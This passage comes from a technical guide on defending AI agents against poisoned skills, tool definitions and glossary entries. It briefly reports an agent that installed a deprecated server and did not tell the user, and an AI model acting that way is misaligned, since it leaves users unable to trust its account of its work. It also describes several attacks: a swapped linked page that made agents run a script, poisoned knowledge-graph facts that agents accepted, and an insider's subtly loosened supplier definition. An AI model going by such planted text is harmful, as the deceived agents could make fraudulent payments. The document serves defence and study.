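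General security tools did worse than the scanners built for skills. Attention Tracker, a prompt-injection detector, flagged all 7,944 skills in the set, so its 100% recall had no practical value. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, raised only six false alarms but caught just 12.9% of the malicious skills. Combining two such tools, so that a warning from either counted, raised recall but also produced the false alarms of both.

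### Why tests on real attacks can mislead

The choice of malicious skills in a test can change how scanners rank. When Guo and colleagues counted only the 703 samples that attackers had really published, VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9% and Snyk's from 28.7% to 77.2%. AI-Infra-Guard, which had been far ahead of both on the full set, fell to 74.0%, behind both.

The wild samples are very uniform, which explains the reversal. Two accounts published 81% of them, and 86.6% deliver malware, mostly through a false prerequisite like the one in ClawHavoc. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the malware-delivery skills but only three of the 33 that stole credentials, so its score on the wild set mostly measures how well it detects one style of attack. Sentry's scanner still caught 97.0% of the malware-delivery group, so the ranking doesn't fully reverse, but a maintainer who relied on the wild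 results would greatly overrate VirusTotal.

The same problem affects vendors' claims. Snyk reported that its detectors for critical flaws had a recall of 90 to 100% on its confirmed malicious skills, with no false alarms on 100 popular skills. But Snyk had used the same scanning engine to find those malicious skills, so the test was unlikely to include attacks that the engine couldn't detect.

The generated samples, which a model wrote to fill categories, may be easier or harder to spot than attacks written by a person with a target. Results on the full set show how many kinds of attack a scanner can detect, and results on the wild set show how well it would have done against the attackers of early 2026.

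### Skills from an unfamiliar source

A scanner that has learned from examples may have learned the wrong thing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, tested this with a second, separate collection. They merged 13 public sources, including MalSkillBench, and removed duplicates and any skill that different sources had labelled differently. This left 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. (MalSkillBench's 3,944 malicious skills shrank to 3,430 distinct ones, so some attacks count more than once in its percentages.)

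The researchers trained three simple detectors that classify a skill by the words or letter sequences in it. They scored these detectors with *macro-F1*, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of a detector's flags that are correct. For one class of skills,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for malicious skills and the F1 for harmless ones. A perfect detector scores 1.

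The best detector scored 0.932 when the researchers split the collection at random into training and test skills, and 0.916 when they kept skills with similar structure on the same side of the split. It scored only 0.665 when they tested it on three sources left entirely out of training.

The detector still caught 802 of the 839 malicious skills from the unseen sources, a recall of 95.6%, but it also flagged 340 of the 545 harmless ones, or 62.4%. Its F1 score was 0.81 for malicious skills and 0.52 for harmless ones, an average of 0.665. The detector had apparently learned what harmless skills from its training sources looked like and flagged most others. One source supplied 455 of the 545 harmless skills, so the 62.4% figure depends heavily on that source's style.

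Three ready-made scanners missed most of the malicious skills on the same test. Cisco's scanner, running locally with rules, flagged only 2.5% of the malicious skills and 1.1% of the harmless ones. NVIDIA's SkillSpector caught no malicious skills with its language model switched off. SkillFortify caught 25.3% but also flagged half of the harmless ones. These results probably understate what the scanners can do, because Wang and colleagues gave them only the main instruction text, without the scripts and other files in the package.

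A detector trained on public skills has not been trained on a company's glossary. Before relying on such a detector, the maintainer should run it on a few hundred existing entries that people have already checked. The fraction it flags is a rough false positive rate for that library, which no published benchmark can supply.

### What the sandbox adds

Truong-Le and colleagues measured how much each kind of evidence contributes. Their detector passes static findings and a sandbox log to a group of language models, which decide whether the skill is malicious. The researchers tested it on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills and varied only the evidence that the models received:

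| Evidence | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | False alarms, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill text and files only | 54 | 21 |
| With static findings | 28 | 3 |
| With the sandbox log | 63 | 5 |
| With both | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox log made the largest difference. With it, the models caught more attacks and cleared most of the harmless skills that had looked suspicious. Static findings alone made the models too reluctant to call anything malicious. Cisco's scanner with a small language model also caught 68 of the 80, but with 40 false alarms. That comparison isn't quite fair, since the hybrid detector used a much larger model. The test was also small, and five false alarms among 60 skills are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 4% and 18%. The design sends a case to a human analyst if the models can't decide after three rounds, but this never happened in the test.

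SkillDetonate, built by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, relies even more on the sandbox, judging a skill by what it does to the operating system. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* explains that stealing a password requires reading it and sending it somewhere. SkillDetonate marks sensitive data when the skill reads it and follows the mark through files, programs, network connections and the agent's context, even if the skill compresses or encodes the data. If a skill writes new instructions for itself while running, the system feeds them back to the agent so that they run under observation too.

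SkillDetonate caught 97% of synthetic attacks and 87% of real malicious skills, with a false positive rate of about 2%. Its results stayed steady on disguised skills, which get past most scanners that only read the files. A check takes about two and a half minutes, which is short for one new entry, but checking a registry of 100,000 skills would take 174 days on a single machine, or three and a half days on fifty.

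Test runs miss real attacks mainly because they record only what the agent chooses to run. If the agent skips a harmful instruction during the test, the log won't show it. An attacker can also write text that steers the agent away from that instruction while it is being tested. A clean result is therefore good evidence about the logged actions but much weaker evidence about the rest of the skill.

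### When scanners disagree

Different scanners rarely flag the same skills on ClawHub. Koc and colleagues compared the results of VirusTotal, a set of static rules and SkillSpector on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, but 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry. After correcting for chance, the researchers found almost no agreement between any two scanners.

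Part of the reason is that the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal looks for known malware and web addresses with a bad reputation. SkillSpector checks what authority a skill requests and whether its author has disclosed what it does. SkillSpector flagged nearly half the registry, including 75.3% of the skills that ClawHub's final review classified as suspicious, but only 14 of the 206 that the review classified as malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206. In 50 cases no scanner had flagged the skill, and the review relied on other information, such as where the skill came from.

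One of the suspicious skills, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, controls Roku television devices. It does what it claims, but it also accepts commands through Telegram, a messaging service, without clearly saying so or limiting who can send them. Another skill, which copies meeting notes to local files, got SkillSpector's highest risk score but still received a clean verdict because it openly describes the access it needs. The scanner's findings were real in both cases, but someone still had to decide whether they were acceptable.

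A language model gave the final verdicts, so the study can't show which scanner was right. It does show that counting votes would be a poor rule. A registry that blocked only what all three scanners flagged would act on 468 skills, and one that sent every flag to a person would create 35,600 reviews. Handling each finding by type makes more sense. The registry can block a known malicious file automatically, but a warning about undisclosed access should go to someone who knows what the skill is for.

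### The base-rate calculation

Because malicious skills are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct warnings. A registry of 100,000 skills might contain 160 malicious ones, close to the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and 99,840 harmless ones.

Cisco's scanner with a model has a recall of 92.7% on MalSkillBench, so it would catch about 148 of the 160 malicious skills. It wrongly flagged 1,465 of the 4,000 harmless skills, or 36.6%. At that rate, it would raise about 36,600 false alarms in the registry, and only about one warning in 250 would be correct. If each warning took ten minutes to check, reviewers would need about 6,100 hours, more than three years of work for one person. VirusTotal would catch about 35 malicious skills and raise about 100 false alarms. One person could check those warnings in a few days, but about 125 malicious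 skills would remain in the registry.

The same sum for other scanners gives:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 160 | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a model | 157 | 23,400 | 0.7% |
| Cisco, with a model | 148 | 36,600 | 0.4% |
| SkillDetonate (recall on real skills) | 139 | 2,000 | 6.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 46 | 2,000 | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal | 35 | 100 | 26% |

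These estimates assume that the benchmark rates carry over to the registry, which is doubtful. VirusTotal's recall was 87.9% on the wild samples. If a registry's attackers resembled those, VirusTotal would catch 141 of the 160 malicious skills. However, the table's count of its false alarms may be too low, because the harmless skills in MalSkillBench had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal. That screening had removed some of the skills that VirusTotal tends to flag. In Koc and colleagues' data, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawHub finally judged clean. At that rate there would be 4,400 false alarms instead of 100. (Koc and colleagues counted every "suspicious" result as a flag, which may be a looser standard than the benchmark's.) The share of VirusTotal's warnings that are correct could thus be as low as 1% or as high as 58%, depending on which recall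 and false positive rate apply.

The rates are also for attackers who submit a skill only once. An attacker who can keep submitting versions until one passes will succeed more often than any of these rates show.

Suppose a small library, such as the purchasing glossary, receives 30 changes a week. Cisco's false positive rate would produce about 11 false alarms, which is annoying but manageable. But with so few changes, a person can read all 30. The scanners then flag hidden characters, links and commands that the reader might overlook, and nobody has to rely on them to decide which entries are safe to ignore.

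### The approved-supplier edit

Normalising the attacker's addition, "or approval is recorded as pending", changes nothing because every character is visible and ordinary. Static rules find no command, web address, key or encoded string in it. A hash lookup finds no match, since the entry isn't a copy of known malware.

A reviewing model would check whether the entry serves its purpose of defining an approved supplier, and it still does. A capable model might remark that "pending" is an odd kind of approval. But companies sometimes pay suppliers provisionally, and the model can't know whether this one does without seeing the purchasing policy. If the maintainer told the model to flag every definition that seemed too generous, it would probably also flag many that the company had chosen deliberately.

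In the sandbox, the agent looks up a test supplier, finds a pending application and pays the test invoice. The log shows the same database query and payment tool call as for a legitimate invoice. No sensitive file leaves the system and no unknown program runs. The sandbox could expose the edit only if somebody had written down beforehand that this supplier must not be paid, and the sandbox run would then be a test of meaning.

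The remaining check is a human reviewer, who must know the policy well enough to object to a bad change. A security engineer who sees only the new entry will find nothing wrong with it. A purchasing manager who compares the old and new versions will notice that a signed contract is no longer required for everyone, and will ask who decided that. The reviewer therefore needs to see the exact change, who proposed it and the reason given. The reviewer should be someone other than the proposer, because the attacker may be one of the four managers or may control a manager's account.

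The program should also queue changed terms from the nightly wiki copy and leave the old entry in force until a manager approves the new one. Otherwise agents can read a change before anyone in purchasing arrives at work.

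## Fixing who published a definition and which version is in force

A manager's approval protects the glossary only if the agents read the approved text. The two database administrators in the threat table could change an entry after the review, and the agents would follow the new wording. To prevent this, the company can record each approved text and have the agents' program reject any other text.

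### From approval to the agent

The full procedure has six steps:

1. *Put the definition into one canonical form.* Two copies of an entry can differ in line endings or in the order of their fields, and each copy would then have its own hash. A program therefore writes out every entry by the same fixed rules first. It must keep everything the model will read. If it drops a hidden character that stays in the agents' copy, a clean entry and a poisoned one can get the same hash.
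2. *Hash it.*
3. *Sign it.* The publisher signs the hash together with the entry's name and version number.
4. *Log it.* The publisher adds the signature to a log that accepts additions but no deletions or changes. On a public log, publishers can also look for signatures in their name that they never made. A company would keep the log for a private glossary on a system that the glossary's administrators can't alter.
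5. *Pin it.* Whoever approves the entry puts its hash on a list. Each time an agent looks up the entry, its program recomputes the hash and compares it with the list before the text enters the context window.
6. *Ask again after any change.* If the hashes differ, the old version stays in force until a person has seen the difference and approved it.

Ordinary code should compare the hashes. A language model can't reliably compute a hash, and an attacker's text might cause it to skip the check.

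In the purchasing example, the approved entry and the altered one might look like this (the hashes are invented and shortened, since a real SHA-256 hash has 64 characters):

> version 7, hash 3b9e: approved supplier: listed in the register and under a signed contract
>
> version 7, hash c41a: approved supplier: listed in the register and under a signed contract, or approval is recorded as pending

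Suppose an administrator adds the last six words directly in the database without changing the version number. The program computes c41a, but its list has 3b9e, so it refuses the entry. The agents keep using their stored copy, and a purchasing manager gets a message showing the six new words. Correcting a comma would trigger the same alarm, so the message has to show the exact change, or the manager will soon approve everything.

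Signatures and pins catch different changes:

| What happens | Signature check | Pin on the entry |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator edits the database | Fails | Fails |
| A manager edits the entry and signs it | Passes | Fails until somebody approves the new version |
| An administrator restores an old, looser version that a manager once signed | Passes | Fails |
| A manager signs a new entry for "urgent orders" | Passes | There is no pin to compare |
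| The policy page that the entry links to changes | Passes | Passes |

The program should refuse entries without a pin, such as the "urgent orders" entry. The list of pins needs its own protection. If a manager can edit an entry and update its pin from the same account, an attacker who takes over that account can do both.

### Identities and expiry dates

Sigstore, an open-source signing service for conventional software, covers part of this procedure. Publishers who use it don't have to guard a secret key for years. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a work email address, and gets a certificate that is valid for a few minutes. The publisher's program signs with a temporary key, and a public log records the signature and the account. Readers must know which account to expect, because anybody can get a certificate for their own account. An attacker who takes over the publisher's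 account can also sign, although the signature will appear in the log.

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for distributing software updates safely. It uses separate sets of keys to sign the files, the list of current versions, and a short-lived statement that this list is still up to date. The most protected keys serve only to authorize and replace the others. A reader rejects an expired statement or a version list older than one it has already seen, so an attacker can't pass off an old signed version as the current one. TUF can also require signatures from several people, such as any two of three managers.

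Expiry matters because a definition can be authentic and unaltered but no longer safe to use. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that the security company Glow found agents installing tool servers from an archived repository. One agent, asked to set up a GitHub connection, chose an abandoned server by Anthropic over the one that GitHub maintains. Glow studied only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server, and in 98% of them the agent had apparently taken the server's name from its training data. In one session the agent looked the package up, read that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. A signature check would not have stopped any of this, but an approval that lapses after, say, six months would at least have made somebody look again.

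### Signed tool definitions and certificates for agents

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposed adding signatures and versions to MCP tool definitions, which carried no proof of origin or integrity. In the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), a tool's provider signs the whole definition, including its description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions.

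When the agent's client program receives a definition, it verifies the signature and rejects the tool if verification fails. It then looks for an earlier approval. If there is none, or if the version is newer than the approved one, the client asks the user for approval. If the version number is the same, the client compares the definition's hash with the stored one and treats any difference as tampering that needs a new approval. Each client decides what to do with an older version. After an approval, the client stores the version, hash and permissions for the next comparison. With fifty purchasing agents running unattended, approval requests would have to go to the maintainer, and the agents would do without the tool until the maintainer replied.

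ETDI deals well with a provider who rewrites a description after approval, but less well with one who changes the program behind it. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose server later starts searching the user's documents. They suggest including a hash of the interface between the tool and its server, so that changing the interface forces a new version. But the server can start copying documents without changing its interface, which leaves every hash the same.

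Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, applies the idea to an agent's whole set of tools. The agent gets a certificate in X.509, the format that websites use, extended with a hash of its skills manifest. The manifest lists each tool's identifier, version, hash and permissions. The agent may use its credentials only while

SHA-256(canonical form of the current manifest) = hash in the certificate

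If an agent with a certificate for writing and testing code gains a web browser, its tools no longer match its certificate, and it loses access until a person or organisation authorises the new set of tools. Verification takes about 97 microseconds in the basic version, so speed is no obstacle. But for closed-source tools, the manifest can contain only a hash of the public description, which leaves the same gap as in ETDI.

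Zhou keeps memories, preferences and other run-time context out of the hash because they change with every conversation. Text that an agent retrieves while working, such as the purchasing glossary, also counts as context. The approved-supplier edit would therefore leave the certificate valid, unless the maintainer listed the glossary in the manifest as if it were a tool.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, tries to prove what a skill cannot do. His tool, SkillFortify, starts from a mathematical model of an attacker who can intercept, take apart, assemble, insert and replay skills anywhere between author and user. It works out what access a skill could gain, on a scale of none, read, write and admin, and compares this with what the skill declares. If the analysis finds a skill safe, the proof guarantees that the skill can't reach resources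 beyond those it declares, but only for behaviour that the model covers.

SkillFortify also writes a lockfile, a list of the exact versions of a skill and everything it depends on. SkillFortify chooses these versions by searching for a combination that satisfies all the version requirements and security limits. The search took a median of 27 milliseconds for a network of 1,000 nodes.

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify's detection on his own set of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills. It raised no false alarms and had an F1 score of 96.15%, which means it caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills. It did far worse in Wang and colleagues' test, which left out the skills' scripts. Bhardwaj reports that his analysis of how information flows through a skill found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed. The lockfile is probably the more useful part for a maintainer, because the proof concerns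 access to resources, and the altered supplier entry needs no access beyond what the purchasing agents already have.

### What is available in late 2026

In April 2026, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of *gh skill*, a command for installing skills from its repositories. Users can pin a skill to a release tag or to a commit, which is one exact state of the repository. The command records a hash of the skill's folder, and the update function compares this hash with the source to find real changes in content. Publishers can also make releases immutable, so even a repository administrator can't alter them later. Without that setting, anyone who controls the repository can move a tag to different content, so a commit is the safer pin.

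Pinning a skill to a version is optional in GitHub's *gh skill install*. According to its manual page, the command fetches the latest release if the user names no version, or the current state of the main branch if there are no releases. GitHub doesn't verify the skills, and warns that they may contain hidden instructions or malicious scripts.

The chip maker NVIDIA signs the skills it publishes for its own products. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that the signature covers the entire skill folder, so strict verification fails if anybody changes or adds a file. The signature format, OpenSSF Model Signing, comes from an industry group for open-source security and also works with a company's own certificates or with Sigstore. In its announcement, NVIDIA says it is "publicly experimenting" with signing skills.

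Three practical details could undo this protection. First, the sample commands in the announcement include an option to ignore unsigned files, although the documentation recommends strict verification for production. Second, NVIDIA distributes the certificate for checking signatures from the same repository as the skills. An attacker who controlled the repository could replace both, so users should keep a trusted copy of the certificate instead of downloading a new one for each check. Third, GitHub's command writes its tracking data into SKILL.md, which changes a signed file. Users who install a signed NVIDIA skill with GitHub's command need to verify the signature first, because the installed copy will probably fail verification.

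Many registries offer less. The security company HiddenLayer described ClawHub's skills in mid-2026 as unsigned.

| Mechanism | What it fixes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | The signer's account, with a public record | Deployed for software |
| TUF | Which version is current, and who may sign | Deployed for software |
| GitHub's *gh skill* | The version of a skill folder | Public preview |
| NVIDIA's signatures | The publisher and content of a skill folder | In use for NVIDIA's own catalogue, as an experiment |
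| SkillFortify | Versions of a skill and its dependencies | Research tool, with signing left to a later version |
| ETDI | The publisher and content of a tool definition | Proposal with demonstration code |
| Capability-bound certificates | An agent's whole set of tools | Research prototype |

A company can build the procedure for its own glossary without waiting for any of the proposals, because it controls both the entries and the program that reads them.

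### Pins that leave parts loose

A pin covers only what somebody included in the hash. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports a finding by James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight. A tool server on a workstation in the company's lab had a fixed version number in its configuration, but over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (the other software packages it needs). Of its 69 packages, 23 changed, including the one for cryptography.

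The program that launched the server pinned the main package but ignored the project's lockfile. Whenever it rebuilt the server, it fetched whatever versions of the other packages the public index then offered. Corelight examined 35 tool servers and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them would fetch packages similarly. The 35 servers came from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's own lab, so the proportion may not hold for tool servers in general.

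Corelight then froze five servers by pinning each to a commit, installing it once from a lockfile with hashes, starting it directly and turning off update checks. Over two weeks it started the five 457 times, and the packages never changed. But frozen software misses security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. Somebody has to check regularly for known flaws, as Lagermann does every night for the servers he maintains, and approve a new set of versions when needed.

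### The AIR test

A link can leave a much larger gap than a dependency, as the security firm AIR showed in a test that became public in June 2026. AIR wrote a skill for people without technical training, named *brand-landingpage*, which offered to design web pages with Google's Stitch tool (The Hacker News, 2026).

The firm first needed the skill to look trustworthy. It submitted the skill in a pull request to a skill marketplace's repository, which held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and the skill then appeared with the repository's stars. AIR also ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

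The skill told the agent to install Stitch's development kit by following documentation on an outside page, and contained no installation instructions itself. AIR owned the page's domain, which at first led to the genuine documentation. Every scanner that AIR tried rated the skill safe, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), a verdict dated 23 April, mentioned the link but wrongly identified the domain as the vendor's and described the download as a standard setup procedure.

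Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one containing instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used these messages to count the agents it had reached. An attacker's script could have read files or moved on to other systems, within the limits of each agent's access.

AIR reports about 26,000 agents, some on company accounts. Nobody has confirmed this, and the firm was about to launch a managed skill marketplace, which gave it a reason to overstate the danger. skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) lists a similar number of installs for the skill, 27,500, but an install doesn't mean an agent opened the changed page. The method is better established than the figure, because it needs only a scanner that reads the package and a page its owner can edit.

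Signing and pinning the skill would not have helped, because its files never changed and every hash and signature would have remained valid. The clone campaign on skills.sh used a setup document inside the repository, so a pin on the whole repository would have covered it. Such a pin would not have covered AIR's page, which was outside the repository.

The maintainer therefore needs to either pin linked content too or forbid the link. The simplest way to pin a page is to copy its text into the definition's folder and remove the link. If the page has to stay where it is, the agent's program can fetch it, compute its hash and withhold it from the model if the hash doesn't match the pinned one. The same applies to anything the agent would open or install by following the page's instructions. On an open registry, a ban on links would block many skills that fetch outside content for legitimate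 reasons. In the purchasing glossary, it would affect little more than the policy page on signed contracts, and the maintainer can copy the relevant paragraph into the entry.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature ties a text to a key, but NVIDIA notes in its documentation that "signing does not prove a skill is safe." The publisher may be dishonest, a thief may hold the key, and a signed tool can contain harmful code.

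A familiar address is even weaker evidence of who publishes a tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* covers a study by the security vendor Ox Security of 15,465 tool servers in three public registries. The servers used 5,095 distinct host names. More than 2% of these no longer led anywhere, and some of the dead names were for sale. Whoever buys one can answer the agents that still connect to it. Clients that know only the address would accept the new owner's definitions, which they would refuse if they also expected the old publisher's key.

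Signatures and pins also do nothing about a definition that was malicious when somebody approved it. Ox Security's *Plug and Pray*, published in November 2026, suggests that this is the usual case. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the company analysed 542,207 software components from July to October, among them MCP servers and skills. All the figures are the vendor's own, and they don't all cover the same population:

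| Finding on MCP servers | Share | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Contained prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | Flagged servers |
| Ran code during installation or loading | 16% | Flagged servers |
| Had an identifiable source owner | 70% | Given only as "MCP servers" |
| Ran on infrastructure that the publisher controls | 67% | Unclear: all servers or flagged ones |
| Were malicious in the first version observed | 82% | Unclear, but almost certainly malicious servers only |

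The 82% presumably refers to malicious MCP servers, since otherwise about four in five of all MCP servers would be malicious. If so, at most 18% of the malicious servers turned bad after Ox Security first saw them. Pinning an earlier, clean version could have kept the attack out only for those servers. For the rest, a pin would have preserved the malicious version. Some of the 82% may have changed before Ox Security first looked, so the share that started out clean could be higher. Even so, screening before approval probably matters more than detecting changes afterwards, at least for public tool servers.

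The 67% points to a limit that better signatures can't remove. When a tool runs on its publisher's computers, the customer can pin the description but can't see which program answers the calls. The purchasing company has this problem with its invoice-reading tool. It can ask for a version that runs on its own machines, or assume that the tool may change at any time and limit what the tool receives.

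### A closed catalogue or an open registry

A signature's usefulness depends on how well someone decides whose signatures to accept. A few people choose what goes into a closed catalogue, but almost anyone can publish in an open registry, which leaves the choice to users.

Open registries offer far more entries and publish new ones at once, but their checks let bad entries through. Between February and May 2026, after ClawHub had added its scanners, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Ox Security submitted a harmless test entry to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it, according to the Russian-language Хакер's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026). Some of the nine might have blocked an entry containing real malware, so the test is better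 evidence of how easily a stranger can publish than of how well the marketplaces detect attacks.

Every entry in a closed catalogue takes work. NVIDIA expects each skill to come with a scan report, a description of its purpose and limits, test tasks with results, a signature and a support contact. A company's skill library can also grow faster than reviewers can read it. In a customer story published by Anthropic, employees of the media agency Brainlabs wrote about 400 skills in four weeks. At half an hour per skill, review would have taken 50 hours a week. Brainlabs has a Claude-powered auditor for its skills, but the story describes it as a tool for finding efficiencies and merging skills, which is different from looking for attacks.

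Review also causes delays, including for corrections to definitions. If the wait is long or the catalogue lacks what people need, some will install skills from elsewhere, and the company will no longer know what its agents read. Human reviewers can also miss problems, as the maintainers who accepted AIR's skill did despite having several days to look at it.

A closed catalogue is still the better choice for agents that can spend money, and it can draw on the open registries. The maintainer picks one version of a useful skill, copies it with its linked pages and dependencies, has it reviewed and signs it with the company's own key. The agents load only from this catalogue, so later changes to the public version have no effect until somebody imports them. The company gives up automatic updates and must look for security fixes itself.

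This arrangement makes the company depend on the few people who hold signing keys. If one key is enough, anyone who steals it can poison every entry, and if its only holder leaves, nobody can correct an entry. Requiring several signatures, as TUF allows, reduces both risks. If a change to the supplier entry needs signatures from any two of the four purchasing managers, a thief with one key can't change it, and two managers can be on holiday without delaying a correction.

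## Checking that a definition means what it should

If a purchasing manager approves the altered supplier entry by mistake, or an attacker approves it from the manager's account, the scanners will find nothing, the signature will be valid, and the pin will protect the wrong text. The change can then be caught only by checking what the entry means.

A misleading definition is the hardest kind of poisoned definition to catch because the agent that uses it does nothing wrong. An agent that follows a hidden instruction departs from its task, and a log may show this. But if a definition wrongly allows a purchasing agent to pay an applicant, the agent that makes the payment has applied the definition correctly, and better reasoning would lead to the same payment. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the definition with something outside it, such as a second source or a set of questions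 with known answers.

### The Oracle Poisoning study

In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle false facts from a source they rely on. The team, from Microsoft and other organisations, used a production knowledge graph of software code with about 42 million nodes. Each node represents an item such as a function or package. Edges record relations, such as one function calling another, and properties hold details, such as whether a security team has reviewed a function. Agents query the graph through MCP.

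The formal definition starts with a graph G = (V, E, P), made up of nodes, edges and properties. An agent A queries it through a tool protocol T and reaches a conclusion:

C = A(T(G))

The attacker changes the graph to

G′ = (V ∪ Vₚ, E ∪ Eₚ, P′)

where Vₚ and Eₚ are the nodes and edges that the attacker added, and P′ includes the properties that the attacker altered. This counts as Oracle Poisoning if A(T(G′)) ≠ A(T(G)) and the agent's reasoning over G′ is internally consistent. The attacker leaves the agent's instructions and tools alone, which distinguishes the attack from prompt injection and from tool poisoning.

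A system is vulnerable when it meets five conditions: agents query a structured store, an attacker can write to it, its entries carry no record of their origin, agents treat the results as fact, and nobody compares the store with the authoritative source. The purchasing glossary met all five conditions before anyone protected it.

In the main scenario, the researchers added three functions to the graph. Together they seemed to show that a program cleans user input before passing it to a database, which would prevent SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input. The cleaning function didn't exist in the real code. An agent that looked for this protection in the original graph reported that it couldn't confirm any. After the researchers added the functions, it concluded that the risk appeared to be under control.

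The researchers then ran this scenario on nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 30 trials each. The agent had to call a graph tool, read the false data and answer whether the code prevented SQL injection. One trial timed out, and the agent accepted the false claim in the other 269. The attack also succeeded in all 270 trials of a second scenario, in which a fake software package was presented as the latest version of a real one.

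The 100% figure depends partly on how the researchers counted. Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 answers accepted the claim with caveats, and not counting these as acceptances lowers its rate to 80%. The form of the question mattered much more. When the researchers asked three of the models for an open-ended security analysis instead of a yes or no, acceptance fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models tended to hedge in these longer answers. The purchasing agents' task is closer to the yes-or-no version because they have to decide whether a supplier is approved before they can pay.

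The researchers also varied the attacker's skill:

| Level | What the false entry looks like | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, naive | Has a suspicious name | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L1, basic | Has a reasonable name, but some detail doesn't fit | 31.6% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| L2, competent | Follows the naming conventions and refers to OWASP | 100% (80% on the strict count) | 100% | 100% |
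| L3, expert | Also refers to reviews and tests that support it | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An attacker therefore only needed to match the house style. An insider can do that from the start in a company glossary, so clumsy wording is not a reliable sign of a poisoned definition.

GPT-5.1 rejected the false claim in every trial when the researchers pasted the data into the user's message, but accepted it in every trial when the same data came from a tool. The delivery method made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. If a maintainer pastes a suspicious definition into a chat window and the model rejects it, the maintainer therefore learns little about what an agent would do after looking up the same definition.

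Another variant is closer to the supplier edit because the researchers created nothing new and only changed the properties of an existing function so that it appeared safe and reviewed. Three models accepted the changed properties in 96.6 to 100% of trials, even when they could also see the earlier values. They treated the difference as a normal update.

The attack mostly failed when the false entries recommended obviously insecure code. Three models followed these entries in only 0 to 20% of trials, because they recognised bad practice regardless of what the graph contained. That ability probably wouldn't protect the purchasing company, because paying a supplier whose approval is pending looks like a business decision, and nothing in a model's general knowledge rules it out.

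### Experiments with altered definitions

The study altered facts about code and did not test glossaries, so applying its results to business definitions is an inference. The inference is reasonable because in both cases the agent looks something up and reasons from the result. However, a model may already associate a word with a particular meaning, which could make it less likely to accept a false definition than a false fact about an unfamiliar function.

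Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, tested whether models follow false dictionary entries. They gave nine models a Mandarin word with a false English meaning, such as "apple" for the word for "programmer", and asked them to translate a sentence containing the word. Across 150 nouns, the models used the false meaning in 75.07% of answers. The rate was 79.58% when the true and false meanings came from the same category, such as two fruits, and both fitted the sentence.

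Even when told directly to ignore the new entry, the models used the false meaning in about 60% of answers, and seven of the nine did so more than half the time. Within each family of models, the larger one followed the false entry more often than the smaller one, so using a larger model is unlikely to solve the problem.

The models adopted the false meaning slightly less often for common words (70.92%) than for rare ones (78.97%), which they knew less well. A term such as "approved supplier" has no fixed meaning outside the company, so a model has even less knowledge that could contradict the glossary. When the researchers replaced "means" with "may mean", the rate of adopting the false meaning fell from 75.07% to 57.34%, and the models' answers depended more on whether the meaning fitted the sentence. But glossaries rarely contain such tentative wording, and agents that doubted every entry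 would be of little use, because following the supplied definition is usually correct.

*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) reports a smaller effect. After the instruction that "letter means mouse", a model completing a sentence about a cat chasing something small and grey became much more likely to write "letter". Averaged over 870 word pairs, the probability of the redefined word rose from 0% to 59%. Part of that rise may come from the model just having seen the word in the instruction, which the paper calls a priming effect.

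*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to testing a business glossary. It gave data-analysis agents correct tables but altered some of what their tools returned. In one kind of test, the tool returned an outdated data dictionary, which explains what a table's columns mean. Averaged over nine combinations of model and agent framework, the agents got 65% of these tasks right. In about a third of the runs where the altered text reached the agent, the agent adopted the wrong answer without checking anything. When the tool swapped the meanings of columns instead, the agents still got 96% of tasks right. Both success rates include runs where the agent never saw the alteration, and the tables had only three to six rows, so the agents could easily check the data themselves.

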